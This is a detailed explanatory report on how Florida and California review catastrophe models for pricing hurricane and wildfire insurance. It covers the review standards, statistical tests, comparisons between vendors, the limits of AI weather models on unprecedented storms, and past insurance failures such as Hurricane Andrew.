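Few hurricane losses are large enough to test a model's estimate of a 1-in-100 loss, so the methods used to check a motor tariff, such as comparing it with last year's claims or auditing it with matched quotes, don't help much. Florida therefore has experts examine each hurricane model before insurers may use it to price home insurance. The legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology for this review in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. According to the Florida statute on the Commission, legislators wanted a panel that would resolve conflicts among actuaries and keep improving the methods behind prices. The Commission decides only whether a model is acceptable, and the state's Office of Insurance Regulation still decides whether an insurer's prices are lawful.

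The Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. The Commission revises them every odd-numbered year, and in 2025 it added three standards and significantly changed 31. Six models passed under the 2023 edition. Five came from companies (Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company and Impact Forecasting), and the sixth was the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. The Commission's list of accepted models omits any that failed or withdrew, so the pass rate can't be calculated from it.

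### One submission, step by step

A firm that wanted a review under the 2025 standards had to apply by 1 November 2026. In its submission, the firm must respond to every part of every standard with evidence, not just repeat the standard. Specialists in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing must certify the submission, and the engineer needs a Florida licence. The Commission posts the final version on its website once it accepts the model. It designs most of its questions so that firms can answer them without revealing trade secrets.

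The Professional Team, outside experts under contract to the state, then looks for deficiencies, such as an unanswered question or a missing form. The Commission meets to confirm the deficiencies and set a deadline for correcting them. If the firm misses the deadline, the review ends and it has to wait for the next edition of the standards, normally two years later.

Next, the team visits the firm. In November 2025 the team had 11 members, who covered the same five disciplines as the certifying specialists. A visit takes several days. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025), the team spent 27 to 29 May 2025 at Florida International University reviewing version 8.3 of the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. Team members send questions in advance, inspect code and claims data, and interview people who use the software. They also have the firm run the model in front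 of them, because a firm working alone could recalibrate it just to produce the desired results. For recent changes, the firm has to trace a requirement through the design and the code to the test that checks it.

If the model falls short of a standard, the team may comment on the firm's proposed correction but may not tell the firm how to fix the problem. The firm can make the correction during the visit or request another review within seven days. If it thinks the team is wrong, it can argue its case before the Commission.

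The Commission then holds a closed session on trade secrets. A 2005 law allowed these sessions because vendors had refused to discuss trade secrets in public, where competitors could attend or read the transcripts. Staff must record the whole session. The firm hands out numbered copies of its slides and collects them before anyone leaves. Team members may not tell commissioners the secrets they learned on site, so the commissioners depend on what the firm presents. The Commission prescribes much of that presentation and the team can recommend additions, but the firm leaves out anything its contracts with third parties forbid it to disclose.

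The commissioners vote in public. The firm first explains how the model meets each standard, the team comments and the commissioners ask questions. The commissioners normally vote once on each of the six groups of standards, but any of them can ask for a separate vote on a single standard. To pass the review, the model needs a majority of those present on every standard. If it fails, the firm has 30 days to appeal.

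Acceptance under the 2025 standards lasts until 1 November 2029, and insurers may use the model in price filings for another 120 days. It covers one version of the model, on named software platforms and with named options. If the firm discovers that its clients are using something different from the accepted model, it must report this at once. The consequences depend on the size of the difference:

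- If no result changes, the firm only has to document the difference.
- If the average annual loss changes by up to 1% in any postcode, the firm has 14 days to correct the model. The same applies to a similarly slight change in the loss for a given return period.
- If a change is larger, the Commission suspends the model immediately, and the firm has 60 days to correct it.

Routine software updates that leave the Florida results unchanged go through a shorter check. Moody's requested one on 20 June 2025, and the Commission (2025) replied in a letter dated 26 June.

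These tolerances protect the consistency of each model's results. A 1.5% change in one postcode is enough to suspend a model. But the Commission reviews each model separately and does not require models to agree, so two accepted models can differ by much more than 1.5% in the same postcode.

### Insurers may not adjust an accepted model

Florida law requires insurers to use accepted models in their price filings and forbids them to modify or adjust the results. Suppose a model gives an average annual loss of $1,000 for a coastal house, but the insurer has inspected similar roofs and thinks $1,200 is more realistic. The insurer cannot file $1,200 as its hurricane cost. It can use another accepted model, or persuade the vendor to change this one and wait for the Commission to accept the new version. The law expressly lets insurers average the results of several models for flood insurance but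 contains no such permission for hurricanes, which suggests that averaging hurricane models would count as an adjustment.

The ban stops an insurer from choosing a reviewed model and then raising its results. It also means the supervisor does not have to argue over every adjustment. But an insurer that notices an error in the model cannot correct it in its filing. The ban applies only to price filings, so an insurer can still rely on its own estimate when it buys reinsurance or decides how many coastal homes to cover. If it believes the filed price is too low, it may sell fewer policies.

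### What the statistical standards test

The Commission has six statistical standards and six statistical forms. Both sets run from S-1 to S-6, but the numbers do not correspond. The forms ask for the following:

| Form | What the firm provides |
|---|---|
| S-1 | Modelled and actual losses for Citizens, the insurer that Florida created for people who cannot find private cover. The firm may keep this form secret |
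| S-2 | The yearly loss at return periods from 5 to 10,000 years, for one set of invented houses and two sets of real insured property |
| S-3 | The probability distribution for each random feature of a storm, the years of data used to fit and to check it, and the test results |
| S-4 | Modelled and actual losses for other insurers, with four comparisons for homes and one for commercial residential buildings |
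| S-5 | The average yearly loss for the whole state, from historical storms and from the simulation, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference |
| S-6 | Losses from 300 hypothetical storms, for the sensitivity and uncertainty analyses |

The goodness-of-fit standard requires modelled storms to agree statistically with historical ones. The Commission gives firms a reference record of 125 years, in which Florida had no hurricane landfall in 74 years, one in 31 years, two in 16 years and three in 4 years. That is 75 landfalls, or 0.6 a year. If storms arrived independently at that constant rate, the Poisson distribution would give about 69 years with none, 41 with one, 12 with two and 3 with three or more. The chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over these four classes and gives a p-value of about 0.11, usually taken as an adequate fit. But statisticians often merge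 classes that contain very few cases, and merging the last two lowers the p-value to about 0.04, usually taken as a poor fit. The Commission warns that this test may not be rigorous enough to show that a model is reasonable.

Another standard limits the error from simulating too few years. In every county, the standard error must be below 2.5% of the estimated average annual loss. If the standard deviation of yearly losses is 2.5 times their mean, a firm needs slightly more than 10,000 simulated years, because 2.5 / √10,000 = 0.025. A computer can easily produce these, but simulating more years cannot reduce the standard error from having only 125 years of real records, which is 2.5 / √125, or 22%.

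This limits how much the Commission can learn from comparing the simulation with history. Suppose historical storms would have caused an average of $5 billion a year in losses to today's insured homes. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval is roughly $2.8 billion to $7.2 billion, so models that predict $3 billion and $7 billion would both be consistent with the record, although one prediction is more than double the other. The Commission asks only that the difference between simulated and historical losses be reasonable by established statistical norms.

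The replication standard requires the firm to compare modelled losses with insurers' actual losses in past hurricanes. The firm must use claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens, and cover Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), as well as Helene and Milton (2024) if data are available. It breaks down results by details such as county and construction type. It must also use the model's own winds instead of a published map of each storm's winds, so the comparison tests the hazard, vulnerability and financial modules together. However, errors in the modules can cancel out if, for example, the winds are too strong and the damage functions too mild. The standard also doesn't require the firm to keep these storms out of model fitting, as a holdout test would, so a good match may partly reflect earlier calibration to the same claims.

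Form S-6 supports two analyses of how storm characteristics affect losses. The firm simulates 100 versions each of a Category 1, a Category 3 and a Category 5 hurricane heading due west across southern Florida. Each version has a different combination of inputs, such as pressure and size. The model places identical $100,000 masonry houses at 682 grid points on land. The sensitivity analysis measures how strongly each input affects the loss, and the uncertainty analysis estimates how much the variance of the loss would shrink if the firm knew each input exactly. The firm has to vary all the inputs at once, because changing one at a time would miss interactions between them.

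In a demonstration with a simplified damage function, members of an earlier Professional Team found these reductions in variance:

| Input | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre to the strongest winds | 16.9% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Shape of the wind profile | 37.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Factor that converts winds aloft to surface winds | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |
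| Pressure at the centre | 14.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Pressure far from the storm | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Forward speed | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For a Category 5 storm, nearly all the uncertainty comes from its size. A modelling firm could improve its estimates more by studying the size of intense hurricanes than by studying their forward speed. The percentages depend on the range the Commission chose for each input, and the analysis cannot reveal an error in equations that all 300 runs share. Only new firms, and firms that have changed their wind model in a way that could affect the analysis, currently have to submit Form S-6. The Commission plans to require it from all firms under the 2027 standards.

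### Standards for artificial intelligence

Two of the three new standards in the 2025 edition concern AI. Standard G-3 covers AI in the hurricane model itself. The firm must have a policy on AI and document whether each AI model is in-house, proprietary or open source. For each use, it must document the data, the training, how the model produces its results and the measures of effectiveness. If a firm trained a neural network to recognize roof shapes in aerial photographs, for example, the team would review the training photographs and the network's error rate. The Commission sets no maximum error rate, so a network that often mistakes one roof shape for another could meet G-3 if properly documented. The reviewers would have to find the problem through the vulnerability or replication standards.

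Standard CI-2 covers AI in software engineering, such as a language model that writes code. The firm needs a written policy that lists permitted and prohibited uses, quality checks on the output, data-handling rules and the people responsible. It must train staff on the policy, review it regularly, and report malfunctions or misuse immediately. The team can examine the types of AI model, their training and test data, and any training the firm did itself. A firm that uses a commercial language model will probably not have the model's training data, and CI-2 does not specify what the team should accept instead.

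The public will learn more about the firm's AI coding tools than about AI in its hurricane model, because CI-2 requires the firm to describe publicly how AI assists its software engineering, while G-3 has no such disclosure item. The firm presents the G-3 details in the closed session. Its public submission must still explain how the model complies with G-3, but a general description of the material the team will see on site is enough.

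The Commission has scheduled site visits for January to April 2027 and votes for May to July, so as of December 2026 no model has completed a review under either standard. It is too early to tell whether the standards catch errors or mainly produce written policies. Florida's approach already differs from that of US bank supervisors, who left generative AI out of their model guidance.

### What "accurate and reliable" means

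The legislature told the Commission to find out which models are "accurate or reliable" but did not define the words. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its applicable standards, written to ensure scientifically acceptable projections. It adds that "accurate" cannot necessarily mean that a model conforms exactly to known facts. It defines a reliable model as one that consistently produces statistically similar results on repeated use, without inherent or known bias.

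The Commission's definition of accuracy is close to circular. The acceptance letter confirms that a model complies with the standards and is sufficiently accurate and reliable, but under this definition compliance largely implies accuracy and reliability. The practical reason is that nobody can observe the true average annual loss. Still, a homeowner who reads that the model behind a premium is accurate will probably think its estimate is close to the true value.

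The Professional Team reports whether, in its opinion, a model complies with each standard, but its instructions bar it from concluding whether the model or any part of it is appropriate. For example, the Commission lets firms adjust the historical storm record for climate change. The team can check the adjustment against the standards, but the commissioners have to judge whether it is a sensible basis for Florida's insurance prices.

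In November 2025, five of the Commission's 12 seats were vacant: those for experts in meteorology, statistics, computer systems and insurance finance, and for an actuary from the insurance industry. The seven remaining members included two other actuaries and a structural engineer. The Professional Team had three meteorologists, two statisticians and two computer scientists. The state therefore still had expertise in those three fields, but mostly among people who are not allowed to judge whether a model is appropriate.

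Florida's chief financial officer fills all five of these seats, and the appointees' terms end when the officer's does, so all five can become vacant at once. At least three were vacant in June 2025. A marked-up copy of the 2025 report shows that Florida State University academics had held the finance and statistics seats, and that the statistician had chaired the Commission. If the seats are still vacant in mid-2027, the Commission will vote on the first AI submissions without a computer scientist.

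### Does acceptance suggest too much certainty?

Weinkle and Pielke (2017), in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, criticize the idea that insurance prices should reflect the "true" risk. They trace it to the assumptions that science can measure the risk accurately and that this measurement should determine the price. Arguments over who should pay for living on the coast then become technical arguments over estimates. They argue that several estimates can be defensible because modellers have to choose between conflicting scientific theories, and that an official finding that a model is accurate hides those choices. Weinkle (2013), in *The Prediction Racket*, had already argued that Florida's officials turn to models to reduce uncertainty and in the process identify ever more risk.

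The Commission partly answers this objection in its findings. It claims accuracy only "given the data and scientific research currently available" and says a model need not match known facts exactly. It also requires firms to report 10% and 90% bounds around their estimates of extreme losses. Because it accepts several models, it does not present any of them as the only correct one. Heitfield (2025), in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, could study disagreement between models because the state had approved seven.

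This answers the criticism that the Commission itself claims certainty, but not the concern about how others use its decisions. An insurer that picks one accepted model must use that model's average loss unadjusted in its price filing, and the bounds do not change the price. Acceptance is best understood as evidence that competent people looked for known kinds of error and had the modeling firm correct those they found, and it is much weaker evidence that the average loss is right.

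*Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (Pielke, Dowton and colleagues, 1999) compared Florida's criteria with those of a credit rating agency, which examined the historical data, varied the model's parameters, compared models with one another and checked the modellers' résumés. Several models could pass all four checks and still be wrong if they shared a mistaken assumption about, say, how often intense storms strike.

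### California's wildfire models

California began to accept catastrophe models for wildfire prices only after every other state had let insurers set prices with them, although such models have existed for more than 20 years (California Department of Insurance, 2025). Under rules adopted at the end of 2024, the department has accepted requests to review models since 2 January 2025. The review, called a Pre-Application Required Information Determination, is meant to settle what information an insurer has to supply about a model before it files prices based on that model.

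The department's model adviser led a six-month review of the first models, in which the public could take part. Consumer advocates participated, according to Verisk, which also mentions a public webinar. Three models completed the process in 2025, and the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* lists a notice for each:

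- Verisk's Wildfire Model for the United States was the first, as Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025) reported on 24 July.
- Karen Clark & Company's US Wildfire Reference Model, version 3.0, was the second, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported its completion about a week later.
- Moody's North America Wildfire Model, version 2.0, was the third.

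All three come from established catastrophe modelling firms that also have hurricane models accepted in Florida. Their success is weak evidence of how California would treat a model built mainly with machine learning, such as one that scores each house's fire risk from aerial photographs. Reviewers can check a simulation's fire, damage and claims modules one at a time. A model that goes straight from photograph to risk score has no such modules, so reviewers would depend more on comparing its scores with records of which houses burned.

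In Florida, an independent panel votes on whether models meet published standards, and its approval expires. In California, the department that reviews the models also supervises prices, and it needs insurers to return to areas they have been leaving. Insurers that use the models commit to writing more policies in high-risk areas, so the department had a reason to want the first models to pass. It also had a reason to be careful, because it must defend any resulting price increases to homeowners.

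## Catastrophe models compared with actual losses

Once Florida's experts have accepted a hurricane model, insurers can compare it with the losses that storms cause. Even after decades, they can learn very little from this comparison about how well the model predicts the largest losses, which matter most.

Suppose a model puts an insurer's 1-in-100-year loss at $200 million, and thirty years pass without a loss that large. The chance of this is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, if the model is right, and 0.98³⁰, or 0.55, if the true chance of such a loss is 1 in 50 a year. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another, is 0.74 / 0.55, or about 1.4. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 58% confident in the model.

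A likelihood ratio of 20 would be strong evidence for the model. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.99 / 0.98, so reaching 20 would take ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.98), or about 295, quiet years in a row. Even if the model were right, a run that long would have only a 5% chance. Normally a few large losses would occur along the way and count against the model, so it would take about 960 years on average to build up that much support. A single large loss is also weak evidence. One loss above $200 million in the thirty years gives a ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the 1-in-50 figure.

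An insurer can get more data by pooling regions, since thirty years in ten regions makes 300 region-years. These provide less evidence than 300 independent years, because the same storm or warm ocean can affect several regions at once. The insurer can also test the model's estimates of smaller, more frequent losses. If the 1-in-5-year loss is correct, actual losses should exceed it about six times in thirty years, which is enough to expose a gross error. But a model can be right about ordinary storms and wrong about extreme ones, which account for most of the average loss. In Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Reference Model Version 4.0* (2023), a submission to Florida's reviewers, simulated losses to the state's insured homes are $32 million in the median year but average $5.4 billion a year.

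### Errors in size and errors in frequency

The average annual loss combines two estimates for each simulated event:

average annual loss = sum over events of (yearly rate × loss)

Suppose a certain kind of hurricane strikes once in 40 years on average and costs $40 billion, which adds $1 billion to the average annual loss. A model that expects it once in 50 years at a cost of $50 billion also adds $1 billion. When such a storm arrives, the claims will show that the model overestimates its cost by 25%, but a single storm provides almost no evidence about how often such storms occur.

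Modellers need different evidence to check a catastrophe model's estimate of the loss from a hurricane and its estimate of how often hurricanes occur. A single hurricane can produce hundreds of thousands of claims, at many wind speeds and for many types of building, so modellers can check the loss estimate within a year or two. They have to check the frequency estimate against the number of hurricanes, which is small.

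### Estimating the loss from a known storm

A firm tests the size of a modelled loss by reconstructing a past storm from its recorded track and winds, running it through the damage functions and comparing the result with insurers' claims. Moody's RMS (2023), Moody's catastrophe modelling business, reports that its reconstructions of the 2016–2020 hurricanes come within 10% of the insurance industry's losses. For a set of losses that clients supplied, it reports a difference of no more than 3%.

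The more detailed comparisons in Moody's RMS's *North Atlantic Hurricane Models Version 23.0* (2023), another Florida submission, vary much more. Each row below covers one insurer's policies and gives losses as a percentage of insured value.

| Storm and property | Actual loss | Modelled loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley (2004), manufactured homes | 6.25% | 6.21% | −1% |
| Andrew (1992), buildings | 6.91% | 8.58% | +24% |
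| Andrew (1992), contents | 4.46% | 3.54% | −21% |
| Andrew (1992), all cover | 5.72% | 6.27% | +10% |
| Wilma (2005), condominium associations | 1.13% | 1.82% | +61% |
| Irma (2017), wooden houses | 0.25% | 0.36% | +44% |

For Hurricane Andrew, the model overestimated damage to buildings and underestimated damage to contents, so the errors partly cancelled in the total. Combining storms can also obscure a large error. In Karen Clark & Company's submission, the modelled loss for commercial residential buildings was 72% too high for Hurricane Matthew and 1% too high for Irma, but only 5% too high for the two combined, because Irma's loss was far larger. An insurer with many condominium associations, or one that covers mainly contents, could have a much larger error than the error in the industry total.

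These comparisons are also not holdout tests. Reinsurance News' *Moody's RMS receives FCHLPM approval for version 23* reports that the new version drew on about $80 billion of additional industry losses, including those from Hurricane Ian in 2022, and on more than $6.5 billion of detailed claims. A close match between version 23 and Ian's losses therefore partly results from fitting.

Estimates that a firm publishes within days of a disaster are a better test, because there are no claims totals to fit yet. Karen Clark & Company estimated the privately insured loss from Ian at about $63 billion, close to the roughly $60 billion that the reinsurer Munich Re later counted. For Hurricane Milton in October 2024, the firm estimated about $36 billion, which was about 44% above Munich Re's count of about $25 billion. Its estimate for the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 was about $28 billion, or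 30% below Munich Re's count of about $40 billion. The two companies do not count exactly the same losses, so a gap of 5% or 10% means little, but the gaps for Milton and the fires are too large to dismiss on those grounds. Hurricane Helene, which struck two weeks before Milton, is harder to assess because much of its damage came from inland flooding. Standard home policies exclude flooding, and totals differ according to whether they include federal flood insurance.

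Later loss counts also change as insurers settle disputed claims and release money they had set aside. E&E News' *Florida Cat Fund in ‘strong position’ before hurricane season* attributes part of the improvement in the finances of Florida's state reinsurance fund in 2026 to lower losses from earlier hurricanes. A modeller's error can therefore shrink or grow for years after a storm, even if the estimate stays the same.

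### The near-term hurricane rates

The best-known test of modelled frequency began in 2006. The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons had cost insurers more than $80 billion, according to Clark (2009), who founded both the first catastrophe modelling company and Karen Clark & Company. The three main modelling firms, AIR Worldwide (now part of Verisk), EQECAT and RMS, responded with a second set of hurricane frequencies for the next five years. Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls over decades, and the firms judged that an active period would push losses above the long-term average.

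AIR first predicted that yearly losses would be 40% above average for 2006–2010, then cut this to 16% in 2007, as Insurance Journal reported. EQECAT's figure stayed at 35% to 37%. RMS still predicted 25% above average after revising its model in 2009. Karen Clark & Company turned these percentages into dollars by assuming a long-term average of $10 billion a year, and PropertyCasualty360 (2010) published the results for the first four seasons:

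| Basis | Insured US hurricane losses, 2006–2009 | Multiple of actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| RMS near-term rates | $54.6 billion | 4.1 |
| EQECAT near-term rates | $54.5 billion | 4.1 |
| AIR near-term rates | $48.8 billion | 3.7 |
| Long-term average | $40 billion | 3.0 |
| Actual losses | $13.3 billion | 1.0 |

By the end of 2010, the largest overestimate had reached $53 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

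The table is weaker evidence against near-term rates than it looks. RMS overestimated losses by $41.3 billion, but the long-term average would have overestimated them by $26.7 billion. About two-thirds of RMS's error therefore came from an unusually quiet period that neither method predicted.

RMS made a similar defense, telling PropertyCasualty360 that its model estimates the average yearly number of landfalls and does not predict how many will occur in a particular five years. Statistically, this is a fair reply. In Karen Clark & Company's own Florida simulation, the standard deviation of yearly losses is 2.8 times their mean, so the average of five years has a standard error of 1.25 times the mean, about three times the 40% increase in dispute. Losses for the whole country vary somewhat less, but five seasons would still be too few to tell the two rates apart.

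The reply also weakens RMS's case, because if five seasons cannot count against a five-year forecast, they cannot confirm it either. Insurers had to decide whether to charge more from the meteorological argument alone. In a passage that Pielke (2010) reproduces, Karen Clark & Company concluded that near-term projections "do not have sufficient credibility" for pricing or for setting solvency standards. The consultancy competed with RMS for clients' attention and now sells its own hurricane model. These commercial interests matter mainly for its recommendation, since its arithmetic is easy to check.

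A fairer test would apply each method to many past five-year periods, using only the data available at the time, and compare its errors with those of the long-term average. It would also count landfalls, which vary less than losses. If the long-term average is 1.7 landfalls a year, the expected five-year total is 8.5, or 11.9 with a 40% increase. Chance alone moves either total by about three, so the test would still need several periods.

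The firms still sell near-term rates, but the increases are smaller. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) insures property on the Texas coast. According to its *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026), near-term rates add 6% to 10% to its average annual loss, depending on the vendor. These losses include thunderstorms, so the increase for hurricanes alone may be a little larger.

Predicting insured losses requires forecasting whether storms will reach insured property, as well as how active the hurricane season will be. The Atlantic produced three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, more than in any year except 2005, according to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2025 Annual Report*. One of them, Melissa, devastated Jamaica, but no major storm hit Florida that year.

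### How far vendors disagree

Comparing models with each other does not require waiting for storms. Florida makes this possible because every firm has to run its model on the same insured homes and publish some of the results. The submissions from Moody's RMS and Karen Clark & Company in 2023 both used the homes insured in Florida in 2017:

| Result | Moody's RMS | Karen Clark & Company |
|---|---|---|
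| Average annual loss, simulated storms | $3.97 billion | $5.36 billion |
| Average annual loss, historical storms | $2.98 billion | $3.70 billion |
| Building damage at 71–80 mph | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Building damage at 111–120 mph | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Building damage at 141–150 mph | 86.3% | 56.0% |
| Contents damage at 141–150 mph | 85.7% | 31.5% |

Karen Clark & Company's simulated loss is 35% higher. When both firms run the storms that actually happened (second row), its loss is still 24% higher, so most of the gap comes from how the models turn a known storm into wind and damage. The remaining difference, a factor of about 1.09, comes from the frequency, strength and location of the simulated storms. The split is approximate because Karen Clark & Company's record runs one year longer and the firm adjusts the strength of past storms for a warmer climate.

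The damage rows come from a test in which Florida prescribes the wind speeds and four reference buildings. Moody's RMS estimates far more building damage at every speed above 60 mph, yet its average loss for the state is 26% lower, so something else in the model must offset the harsher damage functions. The simulated winds at insured addresses may be weaker, or the model may assume typical Florida houses are much sturdier than the reference buildings, which date from 1980 and 1995. A comparison of statewide totals would miss this difference, though it could matter a great deal to an insurer with many older houses.

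Historical losses don't show which total is better. Moody's RMS calculated a 95% confidence interval of −$2.7 billion to +$0.7 billion for the difference between its historical and simulated losses, and Karen Clark & Company calculated one of −$4.6 billion to +$7.3 billion. Both intervals include zero, so both models are consistent with the historical record. Karen Clark & Company also drew 10,000 random samples of 122 years from its simulation, and 95% of them had averages between $3.0 billion and $8.3 billion. The Moody's RMS estimate of $3.97 billion is inside that range.

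The two firms model the number of hurricane landfalls per year differently, although they use nearly the same records. Moody's RMS uses a Poisson distribution, which assumes that storms are independent, and reports that the historical data support this. Karen Clark & Company uses the observed frequencies because it judges that they better represent years with no landfalls and years with several. Florida's reviewers accepted both methods. The choice affects the estimated total loss in a bad year more than the average annual loss, because seasons with three hurricanes are more common if storms cluster.

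Agreement between vendors is not a reliable sign of accuracy. The versions of two firms' models that Florida had accepted under its previous standards estimated average losses of $4.46 billion and $4.55 billion, only 2% apart. One firm then lowered its estimate by 11% and the other raised its own by 18%, so both moved away from the earlier figure of about $4.5 billion.

Texas shows the same spread with more vendors. These are the long-term results for TWIA's policies in force in November 2025, covering hurricanes and thunderstorms:

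| Vendor | Average annual loss | 1-in-100 loss | Change in average annual loss from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $465 million | $7.7 billion | +20.2% |
| Moody's RMS | $374 million | $6.3 billion | +3.7% |
| Impact Forecasting | $323 million | $5.4 billion | +9.4% |
| Cotality | $296 million | $5.4 billion | +0.4% |

The highest average is 57% above the lowest. Impact Forecasting was the only vendor whose model did not change between the two years, so its 9.4% increase reflects the growth of TWIA's insured property. If that growth raised the other models' estimates by the same percentage, the new versions raised Verisk's estimate by about 10% and lowered those of Moody's RMS and Cotality by about 5% and 8%. The disagreement matters because Texas law requires TWIA to arrange funds for at least a 1-in-50 year. With near-term rates, the four models' estimates of that loss range from $3.5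 billion to $4.9 billion.

Outsiders rarely see catastrophe models compared with actual losses. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the state's reinsurance fund, buys results from six accepted models and combines them, but the modellers treat their individual results as confidential (*2026 Ratemaking Formula Report*, 2026).

### AI weather models and unseen storms

Insurers might hope to learn more about rare storms from AI weather models. These neural networks learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then apply that step repeatedly to make a forecast. Once trained, they run far faster than models that solve the equations of physics, so they could simulate a very large number of storms. Insurers would need to know whether the models can produce a storm stronger than any in their training data.

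In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the record. The researchers retrained a model called FourCastNet after removing every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone from its data, then used it to forecast real Category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated them and tended to forecast something closer to Category 2. The model had not learned from weaker storms how strong a cyclone can become. An ordinary accuracy score did not reveal this, because the model's forecasts of everyday global weather were about as good as before.

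Another version of the experiment removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. This model had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had been trained on similar ones in the Pacific. The result is encouraging for Florida, which has a short local record, because other oceans have had many intense storms. It doesn't show that a model could forecast a storm with no precedent in any ocean.

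Later work supports this distinction between learning from elsewhere and extrapolating. In April 2024, Dubai had far more rain than in any storm there in the AI models' training data, yet one AI model forecast it about eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute this to similar or stronger storms from other regions in the training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. In a 2026 comparison listed in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that physics-based models also forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models.

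Newer AI models do better on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) on 178 tropical cyclones. The versions in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But the range of storm strengths in the models' forecasts stayed close to that in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used for training, even after further training on sharper data. ERA5 is too coarse to show the strongest winds near a cyclone's centre. This flaw is serious for an insurer, though minor for a forecaster who mainly needs the track. In Moody's RMS's damage test, an increase in wind speed from 101–110 mph to 111–120 mph raises building damage from 23% to 45%.

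Researchers have also begun to use AI to create events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real hurricane and search for small changes to the initial weather that would have made it much worse. The search is efficient because their weather model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how each change in the initial weather affects the outcome. In their main example, Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, instead turns west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm is more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar cases for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

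An insurer could use the altered Fiona as a stress test, for example to check whether its reinsurance would cover the loss. Adding the storm to a catastrophe model's catalogue would require a yearly probability, which the search does not provide. The storm is plausible because small changes to the weather were enough to produce it, but the insurer still could not tell whether to expect such a storm once in 200 years or once in 20,000.

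*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) describes a method that does estimate probabilities. A physics-based climate model simulates the weather, and an AI model predicts which simulations are heading towards an extreme. The algorithm copies those simulations, drops others, and gives each copy a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose it starts with 100 simulations and replaces them with ten copies of each of the ten most promising. Each copy then counts as a tenth of a simulation. If 40 of the copies end in an extreme event, the estimated probability is 40 × 0.1 / 100, or 4%. The researchers used the method on heatwaves and obtained reliable statistics with a small fraction of the usual computing time. A mistake by the AI model mostly wastes computing time, because the physics-based model determines what happens in each simulation.

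The accuracy of the resulting probability is still limited by that of the climate model. If the model produces too few intense hurricanes, the sampling will estimate the wrong rate very precisely, and insurers would again have only the short record of real storms to check the estimate against.

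## Cases in which insurance models failed

Insurers can seldom test estimates of extreme losses in advance, so some have discovered errors only when claims arrived. The best-documented cases are Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Thai floods of 2011, long-term care insurance in the United States, and a small Californian insurer that failed after a wildfire in 2018. None of these involved machine learning. Root and Lemonade, two US insurers that promoted their machine learning, had heavy losses around 2021 but stayed solvent.

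### Hurricane Andrew

Before Hurricane Andrew, many home insurers in Florida priced hurricane risk from their own past losses. Reinsurers had little more detail. According to Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), they used statewide data and looked at a client's share of the industry's premiums. An insurer with 5% of Florida's premiums would therefore seem to have about 5% of the state's hurricane risk, even if most of the houses it insured were near Miami.

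Both methods treated recent decades as typical, although a few decades without a major hurricane are weak evidence of safety. Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position* recounts that no major hurricane had struck the Miami area since the 1960s, and that insurers had not closely tracked how much people had built there since.

Hurricane Andrew led to 790,000 claims and $15.5 billion of insured losses, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), though the NAIC puts the losses at $20 billion. Counts of failed insurers also differ. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) gives eight, plus subsidiaries that needed a parent company's money to pay claims. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) cites official sources for a count of at least 11, and an industry institute for a count of at least 16 that includes 1993. The failed insurers left nearly 25,000 claims worth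 $500 million unpaid, about 3% of the total.

Insurers had warnings before Hurricane Andrew. *Insurance Geographics* (1997) reports that catastrophes cost insurers more than $35 billion in the four years ending with Andrew, more than in the previous two decades. Other catastrophes caused about $20 billion of those losses. Simulation models already existed, but few insurers used them, according to Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017).

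An insurer could have caught the error by estimating the damage an older storm would do to the houses it insured in 1992. Suppose it insured 20,000 houses near Miami for $100,000 each and charged $400 a year per house for hurricane cover. A storm that caused average damage of 30% would cost $600 million, or 75 years of those premiums. The test requires a list of addresses and a rough guess at the damage, but no estimate of how often such storms occur.

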